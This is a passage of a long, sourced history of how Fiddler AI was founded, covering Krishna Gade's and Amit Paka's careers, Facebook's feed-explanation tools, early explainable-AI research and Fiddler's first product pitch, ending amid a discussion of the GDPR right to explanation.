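# How Fiddler AI was founded: Krishna Gade, Amit Paka and the explanation tools at Facebook

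## Krishna Gade and Amit Paka before Fiddler

Fiddler AI is a Californian company whose software shows businesses why their machine-learning models make the decisions they do. Krishna Gade, an engineering manager on Facebook's News Feed, and Amit Paka, a product manager at Samsung, founded it in October 2018 as Fiddler Labs. In November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike (2026) announced that it would buy Fiddler and use its software to track what AI agents do and why. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own.

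### One refused loan

*AI Explains AI*, Martin's profile of Fiddler on the blog of the chip maker NVIDIA, starts with someone applying for a loan online. The bank's website rejects the application within seconds and gives no reason.

The bank based its refusal on a model, a program that has learned patterns from past data and uses them to score new cases. Here the data are the bank's records of who repaid and who did not. Each input the model uses is called a feature, such as the applicant's income, credit card balance or ratio of debt to income. From these features the model computes a number, say a 30 percent chance of default, and the bank refuses everyone above 20 percent.

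Some models are easy to interpret. If the bank simply adds points for a steady job and subtracts them for a late payment, a clerk can point to the item that caused the refusal. A clerk can't do that with a model that averages a thousand decision trees, or with a neural network, which passes the features through layers of arithmetic. The bank can see the inputs and the output, and its engineers can even print every number inside the model, but the reason for this particular refusal isn't among them. Engineers call such a model a black box. In SiliconANGLE's *Fiddler Labs CEO Krishna Gade revamps AI models for trust and transparency* (2021), Gade contrasted such models with ordinary software, which a programmer can open and read.

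Explainable AI refers to techniques that show how much each input contributed to a model's decision. Suppose a bank's model gives the average applicant a 12 percent chance of default and gives one applicant 30 percent. An explanation divides the 18-point difference among the features: 11 points for credit cards at their limit, 9 for a high ratio of debt to income, and minus 2 for a long spell with one employer. The bank can now tell the applicant what raised the estimate, but it still does not know whether the model is right. The breakdown measures only how far each feature moved the estimate, and a badly trained model can be broken down in the same way.

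### Gade from Minnesota to Pinterest

Most of what is public about Gade's early career comes from Gade himself, mainly from a long interview on Datacast, James Le's podcast about careers in data. He gave the interview about four years after founding Fiddler, when he had good reason to see his earlier jobs as leading to the company. His interpretation of those jobs therefore deserves more caution than the fact that he held them, which is not in doubt.

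He earned his first degree in India. He told SiliconANGLE that while there he admired technology founders such as the creator of Hotmail but had no ambition to start a company himself. He then did a master's degree in computer science at the University of Minnesota, where he worked with professors Vipin Kumar and George Karypis. His main subject was document clustering, which means sorting unlabelled texts into groups by topic. Search engines were then collecting millions of web pages and needed ways to make sense of them.

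*A Comparison of Document Clustering Techniques*, by Steinbach, Karypis and Kumar of the same department, gives a sense of that research. It compares two families of methods for grouping documents. Hierarchical clustering starts with each document in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups. K-means starts with a fixed number of centres, assigns each document to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its documents and repeats. The researchers also tested a variant of K-means that starts with one big group and keeps splitting a group in two. It beat ordinary K-means and, somewhat to their surprise, did as well as the hierarchical methods or better.

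Gade's own published work from this period concerns pattern mining, the search for things that occur together, such as goods in the same shopping basket. The number of possible sets of goods doubles with each added product, so an algorithm has to rule out most of them without examining them. The usual shortcut is to count receipts. If few contain bread and jam, no more can contain bread, jam and tea, so the algorithm can skip every larger set that includes bread and jam. In *Efficient closed pattern mining in the presence of tough block constraints*, Gade, Wang and Karypis (2004) wanted to judge a set by the whole block of data that its items form with the receipts containing them. A set that fails this kind of test may pass when more items are added, so the shortcut doesn't work, and they devised other ways to narrow the search. The paper is solid work on algorithms, but it doesn't deal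 with explaining a model's decisions.

After Minnesota he joined Microsoft, where a team of about 25 people was building a web search engine to compete with Google. He calls it Bing, though Microsoft adopted that name only in 2009. He stayed about five and a half years. On Datacast he says he worked on measuring the importance of web pages from the links between them, the first autocomplete feature in the search box, and bringing visitors from Microsoft's other sites back to search.

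His team also put RankNet into service, a neural network with two layers that scores search results. Microsoft's researchers, led by Chris Burges, described the method in 2005. The network takes the features of a web page for a given query and computes a score, and it learns from pairs of pages of which one is known to be the better answer. If the two pages score *s*₁ and *s*₂, the network's estimate of the probability that the first belongs above the second is

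1 / (1 + e^−(*s*₁ − *s*₂))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the network's weights until these probabilities match the known order as closely as possible. The trained network ranks pages well, but it is a black box in the sense of the loan example, because its weights contain no readable reason, such as a page's title, for ranking one page above another.

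Gade's team checked its progress with a measure called NDCG. It gives credit for each relevant result, with less credit for results further down the page, and divides the total by what a perfect ordering would earn, so the best possible score is 1. The team ran the same queries through Google for comparison. Matching Google was hard, which Gade attributes more to data than to algorithms. Google's toolbar, installed in many people's browsers, collected rare queries that a smaller search engine seldom saw.

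Gade began building tools for other engineers at Twitter, which had about a hundred people when he arrived. Its search function was crude. A web application looked for matching text in an ordinary database of tweets, and it could not keep up as traffic grew. Gade and a few colleagues rebuilt search around Lucene, a free search library designed for documents that arrive in batches, and adapted it to index tweets as people posted them. They called the new index Earlybird. Gade was technical lead for Blender, the layer above Earlybird that combined results from several sources. Blender was partly meant to handle more traffic, because the old front end had struggled with a surge after the tsunami in Japan. It was also meant to make work easier for other developers, who could put together a new kind of search from ready-made steps, such as querying Earlybird, ranking the results and filtering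 them by the people the user followed.

He then built a team for data infrastructure, the systems that store data and move it to whoever needs it. Twitter had bought a small start-up that was developing Storm, a program for processing data continuously as it arrives, and Gade's team made it work at Twitter's scale. Other teams used it to find trending topics, measure advertisements, and supply fresh features to the models that scored them. That last use is the most relevant to what Fiddler later sold, because a model needs fresh data to stay current.

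At Pinterest, a site where people collect images and ideas, Gade became head of data engineering and started again from very little. His team wrote Singer, a program that ran on every web server and sent the server's records to a central stream that supplied several databases. The team also built the company's system for A/B tests, which show a change to a random portion of users, leave everyone else with the old version, and compare the two groups over the same period. Pinterest tested every change to its design or algorithms this way, so a badly configured test could do real damage, and Gade's team needed to find and withdraw it before many users saw it. The team also built Pinalytics, which let analysts turn a single query into a regular report for others to read.

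Gade told Datacast that the common theme of his career was building infrastructure that made a company's own developers, data scientists and analysts more productive. This describes his work at Twitter and Pinterest well. Blender spared developers from writing each search from scratch, the testing system alerted them early when an experiment had gone wrong, and Pinalytics let analysts share their findings. Gade says Fiddler drew directly on his experience with Pinalytics when it built reports on models. The theme fits Microsoft less well, since most of the work he describes there directly served search users. None of these tools explained a model's individual decisions. He began working on that in his next job, on Facebook's News Feed, which he took partly to end about seven years of commuting into the city.

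### Paka at PayPal, Samsung and two start-ups

Paka's career is less well documented, mostly in short biographies on conference and podcast pages. He gives the fullest account himself in *Model Performance Monitoring and Why You Need it Yesterday* (2021), an MLOps Community podcast episode that Fiddler sponsored. He and Gade met as graduate students at Minnesota and later overlapped at Microsoft. By the time of the Datacast interview, Gade had known him for nearly 20 years.

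Paka decided what products should do, unlike Gade, who built systems. His biography for MLOps Community credits him with several online advertising products, including paid search and display advertising, but does not name the employer. At PayPal he led the group responsible for paying by phone in shops. Its launches included a hardware beacon, a small transmitter that let a shop recognise a customer's phone at the till.

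He also founded two companies. Munich Startup's database entry *Flockish* describes the first as a mobile app for discovering and interacting with people nearby, launched in 2011 in Berkeley, California, with at most ten employees. Sources disagree about who bought it. Paka's profile on the recruitment site Wellfound's *Fiddler AI* page lists eBay as the buyer, while AI Accelerator Institute's *Amit Paka*, a speaker's biography from 2026, and Gade both name PayPal. None of them gives a date or a price.

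Both versions are probably true, because PayPal belonged to eBay until July 2015. Rao (2015) reported in *PayPal makes its first acquisition after splitting from eBay* that PayPal's first purchase as an independent company was a different start-up, Modest, in August 2015. Samsung bought Paka's second company in 2015, so he had very probably sold Flockish before the split, when a sale to PayPal was also a sale to eBay.

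That second company was Parable, a social network for creative photography. Product School's *Natalia Burina* lists Burina as founder and chief executive, while Paka's biographies list him as founder, so presumably the two started it together. Burina later led product managers at Facebook who worked on algorithmic transparency, the same broad problem that Gade and Paka took up.

At Samsung, Paka ran the product team for shopping apps. A model chose the products customers saw when they opened the app, and Paka watched the data team struggle with the everyday work of running it. The team had trouble tracking which version of the model was in use, though programmers had long had standard tools for doing this with code. Testing new versions was even harder. Paka told MLOps Community that the team would run the old model for one week and the new model the next. If sales rose in the second week,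 the new model may have been better, or customers may have just been paid. Pinterest's method of splitting users at random and running both versions at the same time removes that doubt, but Samsung's data team found it too difficult to set up.

One advertising campaign seems to have stayed with Paka. Samsung wanted to know whether its customers would buy a product through a chatbot on Facebook Messenger, and he ran a million-dollar campaign to test this. A model picked an audience of 300,000 people from a database of 21 million, but Paka could not find out why it had picked them. If few of them bought anything, the sales figures alone would not show whether customers did not want to shop by chatbot or the model had chosen the wrong customers. He does not say how the campaign turned out.

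Little else about Paka's time at Samsung is public. Martin repeats that the shopping recommendations were Paka's motive for starting Fiddler, but adds no detail from Samsung's side and was writing for NVIDIA, whose start-up programme Fiddler had joined. The story is plausible and specific, but it rests on Paka's word. It also mixes two complaints. Only the chatbot campaign required an explanation of a model's choices. Explanations would not have fixed the trouble with versions and weekly tests, which required better tools for running models.

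### Research on explanation before 2018

Gade and Paka both had to work with black-box models. Researchers were already looking for ways to explain such models, because the most accurate ones were increasingly the ones nobody could interpret. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, invited proposals for an Explainable AI programme in August 2016 and began four years of funded work in 2017 to help users judge when to trust a model. Also in 2016, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin of the University of Washington published LIME, which explains a single decision of any model by making small changes to the input and fitting a simple, readable model to the results. In 2017 Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan of Google introduced integrated gradients, which divides a neural network's output among its input features. Taly later became Fiddler's head of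 data science.

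## Explaining the News Feed at Facebook, 2016 to 2019

Gade joined Facebook in 2016 and spent nearly two years on News Feed, the stream of posts users see when they open the site or app. He built a team called the ranking platform, which made tools for the engineers whose models ranked the posts. On Datacast, he says there were many such engineers but they had poor tools for understanding and monitoring their models.

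### How ranking became hard to explain

Facebook's News Feed ranking gives each post a score and shows the highest-scoring posts first. Hao (2021), in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, an investigation for MIT Technology Review, traces the method to Facebook's advertising business. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who came from Microsoft in 2012, ran a team whose models predicted which users would click on which ads. The News Feed team adopted the idea, training models to predict who would like or share a post and moving posts with high predictions up the page.

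Gade told Datacast that a single logistic regression did this work in 2012. A logistic regression gives each feature a fixed weight, adds up the weights that apply, and turns the total into a probability with the same curve that RankNet used. Suppose the total starts at −2, gains 1.5 if the user has recently commented on a friend's posts, and gains 0.8 if the new post is a video. The total for the friend's video is then 0.3, which the curve turns into a 57 percent chance of a like. Without the recent comments, the total would be −1.2 and the chance 23 percent. An engineer can see from the weights why the video ranks so high.

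According to Gade, within four years Facebook had moved to ensembles, which combine the outputs of several large models, some of them neural networks. One model might raise a video's score only for people who usually watch to the end, while another might lower it for people on slow connections, so nobody could look up a single weight for "video" anymore.

Gade was not at Facebook in 2012 and may be rounding the date. In Hao's account, the advertising methods took about a year from Quiñonero Candela's arrival to prove effective, and the News Feed team adopted them only after that. Quiñonero Candela later built FBLearner Flow, a system that let engineers with little AI experience train and deploy a model within days. By mid-2016, more than a quarter of Facebook's engineers were using it, and they had trained over a million models.

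Facebook judged these models by their effect on engagement, which does not require knowing why a model put a given post at the top. Gade told Hao that engineers tried a new model on a small share of users and measured the change in likes, comments and shares. If engagement fell too far, they discarded the model, and otherwise they released it and kept watching. Every few days his engineers got an alert that likes or comments were down, and they had to find the cause and decide whether a model needed retraining.

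The 2016 US presidential election made it harder for Facebook to accept News Feed models that its staff couldn't explain. Gade told Vanian (2021), in *Why investors are backing this former Facebook manager's 'explainable A.I.' startup*, that when he started on News Feed, Facebook was reeling from press scrutiny and users' distrust over propaganda and fake news. In an interview in InApps' *Fiddler Drills into the Decisions Behind AI Decision-Making* (2022), he recalls the questions that followed, such as why a story was spreading or why one publisher was doing so well. He told the investor Matt Turck that the usual answer had been "I don't know. It's just the model," and that executives and product managers would no longer accept it.

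Even a perfect explanation of the ranking can't answer one question on the list Gade gave SiliconANGLE, which is whether a story is real or fake news. An explanation might show that a false story ranked high because the user's friends were all commenting on it, which is what Facebook had trained the model to look for. Hao cites an internal presentation from 2016 in which a Facebook researcher, Monica Lee, said the company's own recommendation tools accounted for 64 percent of all joins to extremist groups. Engineers could have explained every one of those recommendations without solving the problem, because it came from the goal of raising engagement. Gade seems to agree. He told Vanian in 2021 that Facebook's continuing trouble with disinformation involved product, community and policy, and was "beyond technology".

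### The feed debugger

Gade's team began by asking the ranking engineers what slowed them down, and one of the main answers was complaints from colleagues. When someone at Facebook complained about the quality of their feed, an engineer could spend hours working out whether the data, the model or a feature was the cause. The team built its first project, the feed debugger, to shorten that search.

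Gade lists four things an engineer could check with it. To see how they fit together, suppose an employee reports that her feed is full of posts from a gardening group she hasn't visited in months.

1. The engineer looks at which model scored her feed. If a server is still running an old version, the ranking may reflect habits she has since dropped.
2. The engineer looks at the experiments she is in. Facebook constantly tested changes on portions of its users, and someone may have set up a test wrongly, so that it boosts all group posts when it should boost only new ones.
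3. The engineer checks the data. If the record of her recent visits stopped arriving in spring, even a good and current model is working from a picture of her that is months old.
4. The engineer looks at the features of one particular gardening post, to see which of them scored unusually high or low. A count of 400 visits to the group, where most members have fewer than ten, would point to a broken counter or to an employee who visits more than she remembers.

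Only the fourth check comes close to explaining a decision in the sense of the loan example. The other three find faults in the systems around the model, and an engineer could run them without knowing how the model weighs its inputs. Gade does not say how the debugger handled the fourth check. It may have divided a post's score among its features, or it may have displayed their values and left the engineer to judge. He told Turck that the work was "just plain, simple debugging".

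Gade is nearly the only public source on the Facebook debugger, but engineers at LinkedIn have described a very similar tool. *Relevance Debugging and Explaining at LinkedIn* (Qian and Qiu, 2019) lists common faults, including stale data, poor features, problems with A/B tests, and features whose values differ between the offline system and the live one. An engineer could use LinkedIn's tool to overwrite a feature or swap the model and see how the ranking changed, or to compare the features and scores of two items. The tool could also replay a feed. Rankings change over time, and a post may have moved or vanished by the time an engineer investigates a complaint, so LinkedIn stored the features and scores as its services produced them. Because the records showed what individual members had seen, the company limited how long it kept them and allowed only employees to use replay.

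Qian and Qiu gave their talk in May 2019, after Gade had left Facebook. It can't confirm any detail of his account, but it makes the account easier to believe, because another company with a feed had the same faults and built a similar remedy.

According to Gade, the debugger started as an intern's project and grew into a large team devoted to feed quality, though he told Turck that "one developer" had started it. The team grew partly because of the number of complaints from Facebook employees, all of whom used Facebook themselves. It had to pick out the real bugs from these complaints and fix those first. Gade's engineers also built tools for setting up and analysing experiments, and dashboards that showed executives the results before they decided on a launch. He had built similar tools at Pinterest.

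### From employees to the public

The next version, for the people who complained, was a tool called "Why am I seeing this?" that Facebook gave to all its employees. It explained in ordinary language why a post was in their feed. An employee who thought the reasons were wrong could file a ticket with the feed quality team. In the gardening case, someone might read that she often interacts with the group and report that she doesn't. The engineer would then have a specific error to start from instead of a general complaint. Gade says that this improved feed quality for a time and that people as senior as the chief product officer paid attention to the tools. He gives no figures for the tickets or the improvement.

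Facebook announced a public version, "Why am I seeing this post?", on Sunday 31 March 2019, according to KTVU's *Facebook now explains why you saw a post on the News Feed* (2019). The fullest description is the launch post by a product manager, Ramya Sethuraman, in *Why Am I Seeing This?*. (She is not the Anusha Sethuraman who later ran product marketing at Fiddler.) A user opened the menu in the corner of a post and first saw the connection that had brought it there: a friend, a group the user had joined or a page the user followed. Below that came the information that generally has the most influence on the order of posts, in three kinds:

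- how often the user interacts with posts from that person, page or group;
- how often the user interacts with that type of post, such as videos, photos or links;
- how popular the posts shared by the people, pages and groups the user follows are.

For each kind, Facebook gave examples of the interactions that counted. The panel ended with shortcuts for unfollowing the source, putting it at the top of the feed or changing privacy settings. Sethuraman says Facebook added the shortcuts because users in its research had said that learning about the algorithm was not enough if they couldn't do anything about it.

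She wrote that the feature was available "starting today", but the release seems to have been gradual. Almost two months later, Kevin Chan of Facebook told Canadian parliamentarians that the company had introduced the feature in some markets as a test (openparliament.ca, 2019).

A user of the public feature learned much less than an engineer with the debugger. If a cousin's holiday video appeared near the top of the feed, the user could find out that the cousin was a friend, that the two of them interacted often and that the user liked videos. Sethuraman said only that these three kinds of signal "generally" count most. Facebook did not say how much each had added to this video's score, or why the video had ranked above the post below it. The engineer could see the video's features, the model that had scored it and any experiment that had affected its ranking.

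The difference is greatest when something has gone wrong. If an old model or a faulty experiment had pushed the video up, the user would probably have read the same friendly sentences about the cousin. Employees could file a ticket and have an engineer look, which was a partial remedy. The public version had useful controls that let users change their own feeds, but these didn't show whether the ranking was working. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta, Facebook's parent company, would offer more by publishing 22 "system cards" on how AI ranks content on Facebook and Instagram and extending "Why am I seeing this?".

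### Who gets the credit

SiliconANGLE's *Fiddler Labs raises $10.2M to develop its artificial intelligence engine* (2019) puts Fiddler's founding in October 2018, about five months before the public launch of "Why am I seeing this post?", so Gade was not leading the team when it released the feature. This complicates the shortest version of Fiddler's founding story, in which Gade led the team behind the feature and then set out to build the same thing for everyone else.

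Sethuraman does not mention Gade in the launch post, but this proves little, since she mentions no other engineer and companies seldom thank people who have left. She appears with a researcher, Laura Rivera, in the accompanying video, which Facebook introduced in *More Clarity, More Control* (2019).

Accounts of Gade's role differ. An early speaker's biography, Data Council's *Krishna Gade*, describes him as leading the team that built "Why am I seeing this?". Martin, on NVIDIA's blog, is more explicit and credits Gade's team with the public feature by its full name. Insight Partners, which led Fiddler's 2021 funding round, wrote that he led the team that built explainability tools for the News Feed models. That description covers the debugger but not the public feature. Reporters were more careful, with Business Insider describing him as part of the team that built tools for Facebook's internal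 teams and Vanian writing that he helped build tools that developers used to find bugs.

Gade often claims less credit for the feature than his biographies give him. In AIM Research's *Unlocking AI for All*, he says he "contributed to tools like" it, and in the InApps interview he describes a cross-company effort that eventually led to a version for users.

Most of these accounts can be true together, since a manager both leads a team and belongs to it. Only Martin's version is hard to defend as written. Most likely, Gade ran the group that built the debugger and had a large part in the employee version, and others at Facebook turned that version into a public tool, doing much of the work after he left. Their share was probably not small, given the user research that Sethuraman describes.

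### Whether it was the first

Gade also told Datacast that "Why am I seeing this?" was the industry's first explainability tool at large scale. Facebook's own earlier tool for ads is the obvious challenge to that claim. *Facebook offers users control on ads viewed*, a news report of 12 June 2014, describes a tool that users could open from every ad to learn why they were seeing it, and to add or remove the interests Facebook used to choose ads for them. Sethuraman dates "Why am I seeing this ad?" to the same year. She makes a narrower claim than Gade for the 2019 feature, that it was the first time Facebook had put information on how *ranking* works into the app.

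In Fiddler's *The Key Role of Explainable AI in the Next Decade*, Gade recalls that if an executive had asked "Why am I seeing this ad?" in 2016, his team could not have answered, or not quickly enough. Facebook already had a public button with almost exactly that label, introduced two years earlier. Gade could still be right, because an ad reaches a user in two stages. A garden centre asks Facebook to show its ad to homeowners over 40, and then Facebook's models choose which of the many people who qualify will see it. Facebook can report the garden centre's request without looking inside a model. If Gade remembers correctly, the button did not give the kind of answer his team was after.

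The ad tool's explanations had problems even at the simpler stage. For *Investigating ad transparency mechanisms in social media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues tested the tool by placing their own ads. Because they had chosen the audience, they knew what a complete explanation should contain and could compare it with Facebook's. According to Privacy International's summary, the explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Facebook later acknowledged part of this when it announced a fuller version. Until then, according to CDRinfo's *Facebook to Provide More Information About Ads and How You Can Adjust Them*, the tool had highlighted only one or two of the most relevant reasons. The garden centre's customer, for example, might have been told about the age limit but not that the ad was aimed at homeowners.

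But the same argument weakens the News Feed feature's claim to be first. If the 2014 tool doesn't count because it left out the model's part and gave only some of the reasons, it's doubtful that a panel of signals that *generally* matter does. The employee version may have a better claim, but outsiders never saw it and can't compare it with whatever other companies were using internally. Gade's "first" is accurate only if it means that Facebook was early in telling ordinary users something about how it ranks a feed.

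Gade told Turck that "explainability" was not yet a coined term when he was at Facebook. Taken literally, that is wrong or very nearly so, since DARPA put out the call for its Explainable AI programme the year he joined the company. He was probably describing how his colleagues talked, who called it debugging. By the time he was giving conference talks as Fiddler's chief executive, his Data Council biography called the result "Facebook's explainability feature".

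## The founding of Fiddler Labs and the problem it set out to solve

Gade told Datacast that he had long wanted to start a company selling tools to other businesses, but was waiting for a problem good enough to justify the risk. Explainable AI met his three criteria. The problem was technically hard. Solving it could directly benefit society, which he thought was rare in business software, where someone who builds a better database is usually several steps away from the people it helps. And companies would pay for it, because executives worried about their models as much as developers did.

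Part of this reasoning can't date from 2018, because Gade mentioned ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion, both released in 2022, to show how mysterious AI seemed to executives. He also reasoned that Facebook and Google could afford to build their own explanation tools while most companies could not, which fits 2018 better.

One of Fiddler's first investors remembers a less orderly search. *Our Investment in Fiddler Labs* is by a partner at the venture fund Haystack who also worked with Lightspeed Venture Partners, almost certainly Semil Shah. At the beginning of 2018 he was about to back a start-up with two founders, but they decided to part ways on the morning he planned to call and tell them. A few months later he invested in a company run by one of them, and a few months after that he heard that the other had a new idea. He then introduces "my old friend Krishna Gade and his new co-founder, Amit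 Paka". He doesn't explicitly say that Gade was the other founder, but the story makes little sense otherwise. If so, Gade had been ready to start a company with a different partner, and apparently a different idea, before he settled on explainable AI.

Gade had never started a company, and he wanted a co-founder who had and whom he already trusted. Paka met both criteria, and he led Fiddler's product work for its first three years. According to VentureBeat's *Fiddler raises $10.2 million for AI that explains its reasoning*, Gade was already looking for ways to explain models outside Facebook when he got back in touch with Paka.

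They founded the company in October 2018 and raised $3 million that month. Lightspeed led this seed round, the first money from professional investors, and Haystack and Bloomberg Beta joined it, according to *$10.2 Million Funding and Tag of Explainable AI Engine* in MarTech Series. The amount comes from the company, which repeated it in a press release two years later. Haystack's partner says that several strong funds wanted to invest, so he wrote a term sheet himself and committed more than he ever had in a first investment. He says one main reason for his confidence was that he had known Gade for a long time. Investors had little else to judge so early, and Gade says that at this stage they are mostly betting on people.

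### The name, the office and a possible third founder

Gade explains in Fiddler's *How Explainable AI Keeps Decision-Making Algorithms Understandable, Efficient, and Trustworthy* that the company's name comes from the first feature it built, which let people "fiddle" with a model's inputs and watch the output change. For the loan applicant with a 30 percent chance of default, a bank employee could enter a lower credit card balance and see the estimate drop to 19 percent, just under the bank's limit. The employee could then restore the balance, add five years with the same employer, and see almost no change. Unlike dividing the 30 percent among the features, this shows what would have changed the decision, which is often what a refused applicant most wants to know.

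He told AIM Research much the same story about the name's origin, but used "tinker" instead of "fiddle". Both accounts are recollections, but they agree, and no one has offered a different one.

Sources disagree about where the company was first based. Business directories usually list Palo Alto, and YesPress's profile of Gade says he founded the company there. But VentureBeat and FinSMEs (2019) both placed it in Mountain View in September 2019, and Gade remembers when the whole staff fitted into a small office there. By August 2020, Fiddler (2020) was issuing press releases from Palo Alto, and it gave a Palo Alto address in the SEC's *Form D* (2024), the notice a company files when it sells shares privately. Most likely Fiddler spent at least part of its first year in Mountain View and moved to Palo Alto by summer 2020, and later profiles mistook the current address for the original one.

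YesPress also lists a third co-founder, Manoj Cheenath, as do two directories, Preqin's *Fiddler* and Employbl's *Fiddler Labs*. These sources may not be independent, since directories often copy one another. Fiddler's announcements from 2019 and 2020 name only Gade and Paka, as do Wellfound and *Fiddler*, the portfolio page of lead investor Lightspeed. Cheenath may have been an early engineer whom someone mistakenly listed as a founder. Without a statement from him or the company, it is safer to count only Gade and Paka as founders.

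### A platform for everything

Fiddler introduced itself to the public in an undated blog post, *Introducing Fiddler Labs!*. The post probably appeared around New Year 2019, two or three months after the founding. It opens with Tennyson's lines about ringing out the old year and ringing in the new. On 19 February 2019, Lightspeed's *Fiddler Labs and the Future of AI* referred to a product strategy that Fiddler had "recently announced", probably in this post.

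The founders named two problems, and the first was cost. A data scientist at an insurer might train a good model in a few weeks, but the insurer then needs systems to prepare and label the data, run the model for thousands of customers a day and detect when it goes wrong. Fiddler argued that the software on sale for this was clumsy and limited, especially software that companies installed on their own machines. Companies therefore had to rent a platform from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or build their own. Many also couldn't tell whether AI would pay for itself, so they waited for a single perfect project.

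The largest technology companies had built their own AI platforms. Fiddler listed Facebook's FBLearner, Uber's Michelangelo, Google's TFX and similar systems at Netflix, Twitter and Airbnb, and called this kind of infrastructure an "AI Engine". An AI Engine allocates computing power, deploys models and tracks a company's AI projects, but it doesn't have to explain the models' outputs.

The second problem was trust, by which Fiddler mostly meant bias. It pointed out that nobody can run a randomised experiment on race or gender. A bank, for example, can't assign applicants a different gender and see who repays. Fiddler concluded that a company has to watch its data at every stage, from collection to the finished model.

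Fiddler's answer to both problems was a new kind of AI platform, "The Explainable AI Engine". The post uses the word "explainable", or any related word, only in that name. It does not describe how a customer would find out why a model had made a particular decision, or mention fiddling with inputs. Taken at face value, the post described a version of FBLearner for everyone outside Facebook, with more attention to bias.

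Gade later gave a different order of events, telling Turck in 2022 that Fiddler had started with explainable AI and then expanded into monitoring. He recalled that companies such as DataRobot already sold tools for building models faster. He said he had expected businesses to combine the best tools for each step, leaving room for one that explained and monitored models. His account fits the company of late 2019 well, but the launch post is better evidence of the original plan because Fiddler wrote it at the time, and it shows a much larger ambition. The founders may always have meant to begin with explanations and advertised the whole platform to attract attention, but they didn't say so.

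### From building models to explaining them

Lightspeed's article already leaned towards explanation, summarizing the customer's question as how to build and deploy a model while understanding exactly how it makes decisions. But Lightspeed still expected companies to use Fiddler to build and deploy AI, alongside their existing tools. In *Data Council 2019*, a conference talk description, Fiddler said only that its engine would help people who work with models to trust and understand them.

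By September 2019, when Fiddler announced its next funding round, it expected customers to bring their own models. It called its engine "pluggable". A bank, for example, could keep its data where it was, train a model with any software, and connect both to Fiddler, which would explain the model's decisions, analyse its behaviour and monitor it continuously in use. Fiddler's pitch no longer included labelling data or allocating computing power. The product kept the name "Explainable AI Engine", but it now worked on top of other companies' platforms. SiliconANGLE still used some of the older language that month, writing that the engine would help companies deploy models.

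The narrower plan was more realistic for a company with $3 million. Amazon and Google already rented out complete platforms, and a small start-up with its own platform would have had to match them at every step. Fiddler could more easily sell a bank one thing that the bank's existing tools did badly.

Fiddler illustrated the new pitch with a hypothetical customer over 65 who asks her bank for a higher credit limit. A model gives her a low score, the bank refuses, and the employee who has to tell her doesn't know why. The company wrote that with its engine, the bank would quickly find that the model treated her as an outlier because everyone in the training data was between 20 and 60.

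An explanation alone would not show the bank that its training data contained nobody over 60. Suppose the average customer scores 70 and she scores 45. A breakdown might attribute 20 of the missing 25 points to her age, which would be a good reason to investigate, but a model trained on plenty of older customers could also give her a lower score because of her age. To find the gap in the data, someone would have to look at the customers' ages, and a simple chart would be enough. If the bank had left age out of the model, changing her age would not affect the score, even if the model had picked up age indirectly, for example from how long she had held her account. Fiddler's engine was supposed to analyse data as well as explain decisions, so the example isn't unfair to the product, but it credits explanations with a finding that would come from examining the data.

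Fiddler's other example is better. A neural network had learned to find cancer in chest X-rays, and an explanation highlighted the parts of the image that had most influenced it. These turned out to be a radiologist's pen marks. The explanation exposes the error directly, and a test on more X-rays from the same hospital might have missed it, because those would probably have had pen marks too.

### Whether a lack of explanations kept AI out of use

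Fiddler's commercial claim was that many large companies chose not to deploy AI because they could not explain it. It called explainability "the missing link" between a trained model and one in use. Fiddler had been talking to possible customers for a year, so it probably did not invent the claim, but people who agree to meet a company that sells explanations are likely to be worried about them already.

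Fiddler's staff sometimes made a more modest claim. Anusha Sethuraman, who ran its product marketing, told Martin that explainability was "one of the things" that could help get AI into production. Gade later described an executive at a very large insurer that created many models it never used. The insurer's staff didn't know which model was best or whether it would perform well in production, and they had no good tools for measuring it once it was in use. They also couldn't see in any depth how the models worked. Better explanations would have solved only this last problem.

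Fiddler contributed to the best early research on how companies used explanations. Ankur Taly, by then its head of data science, co-wrote *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020) with Umang Bhatt, Alice Xiang and seven others. They interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations, asking what kinds of explanation they used, for whom and why. Most of the explanations were for the engineers who built the models, who used them to find faults, and few reached the people affected by the decisions.

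The interviews don't show whether missing explanations kept models out of use, because the researchers did not count abandoned models or compare the reasons for abandoning them. They do conflict with another part of Fiddler's pitch, its September 2019 claim that its engine would let anyone affected by AI understand why a decision was made. A few months later, Fiddler's head of data science reported that companies mostly used explanations the way Facebook's engineers had used the feed debugger.

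British regulators asked the question more directly, and in finance, the industry Fiddler cared about most. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 106 firms for *Machine Learning in UK Financial Services* (2019). Two-thirds were already using machine learning, and the biggest obstacles they reported were old computer systems and limited data. When the regulators repeated the survey in 2024, three-quarters of firms were using AI. Forty-six percent of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34 percent said they understood it fully. Many of the models came from other companies.

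So financial firms were quite willing to use models they did not fully understand, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that explanations were a missing link. Yet 81 percent of the firms using AI in 2024 also used some method of explaining it, most often a measure of how much each feature mattered. Some might have held back from using AI without such methods, but the survey doesn't measure how many. Fiddler was right to expect demand for explanations, even if it exaggerated what companies would refuse to do without them.

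### The right to an explanation in Europe

Fiddler also told customers that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gave people "a right to explanations for any automated decision". Haystack's partner had said more cautiously that the GDPR introduced the concept of such a right.

Lawyers were arguing about this when Fiddler wrote it. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi had made the case against a right to explanation in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. They distinguished a general description of how a system works, such as which kinds of data it uses, from the reason for a particular decision, such as refusing someone a loan. The GDPR mentions an explanation of a decision already reached only in recital 71, part of the introduction, which helps courts interpret the law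 but isn't binding. Article 22, which is binding, lets people contest the decision, give their side and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which Wachter and her colleagues took to mean the general description.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is hardly meaningful if it doesn't help a person use her other rights. A borrower who knows only that the bank considers income and debts will struggle to contest a refusal.

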